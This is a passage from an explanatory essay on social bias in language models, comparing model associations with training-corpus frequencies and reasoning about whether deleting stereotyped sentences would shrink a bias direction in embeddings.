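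The paper's tables list only 17 of the 32 differences, and 16 of those can be compared with the corpus rates. Thirteen of the 16 contradict the corpus, but seven of those would agree with it if a single word had appeared once more or once less. The finding about "refused" is better supported, because the word appeared about 20 times when 10 would be expected at the rate for White patients. Soetan acknowledges that overall word frequencies are a limited standard of comparison and that inserted phrases such as "Black female" may be rare in real notes.

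Some speech translation models also depart from their training text. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined models that have to choose a grammatical gender for words that refer to people. None of them closely matched the gender each word had most often in the training data, although the data's general lean towards masculine forms clearly influenced them. They seem to have learned a broad masculine default as well as facts about particular words.

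These results suggest that a model does not simply reproduce each pair's frequency in its training text, but they are consistent with the text shaping its associations. Soetan argues that rebalancing the training data is unlikely to be enough to remove the biases. That may be true, but comparing one finished model with its corpus cannot establish it. The retraining experiments show that changing the text can reduce stereotyped behaviour, at least in the models and tests used.

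### Would deleting stereotyped sentences work?

The theory of word embeddings suggests that cleaning a corpus by deleting the sentences that link a group with a trait, such as women with nursing, might do little to the corresponding direction. Take the earlier pattern with a strength of 0.1 across 1,000 words, which has an eigenvalue of 100, and suppose that 10 of the words refer to the groups and 50 refer to traits. Setting every entry between these two sets to zero changes 1,000 of the million entries in the table and lowers the eigenvalue only to 99.9. Each trait word loses 10 of the 1,000 associations that determine its position, so it moves about 1% closer to neutral. Deletion would have a larger effect if the direct associations were stronger, but the rest of the vocabulary could still sustain most of the direction, just as it kept the months in a circle.

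This is an inference from a simplified model, and nobody seems to have tested it on social directions in a transformer. The nearest test is another experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues, on facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". They chose facts that a model had learned during a particular stretch of training and repeated that stretch without the documents that mentioned both names. Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what the model would have scored by always giving the most common answer. It fell to that level only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name, up to 44% of the total.

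The models may have learned some of the facts from earlier training documents, which the researchers did not change. They may also have inferred facts by combining several documents, or learned them from words with similar representations. The last two possibilities would also make social associations hard to delete. But the comparison is loose because a fact about two names involves far fewer words than a pattern such as gender.

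Testing the inference would require measuring the direction as well as the model's answers. Benchmarks such as WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs test for explicit stereotypes, which such a filter removes. A model trained on the filtered text could therefore score better on them even if thousands of weaker associations kept the direction almost as large as before.
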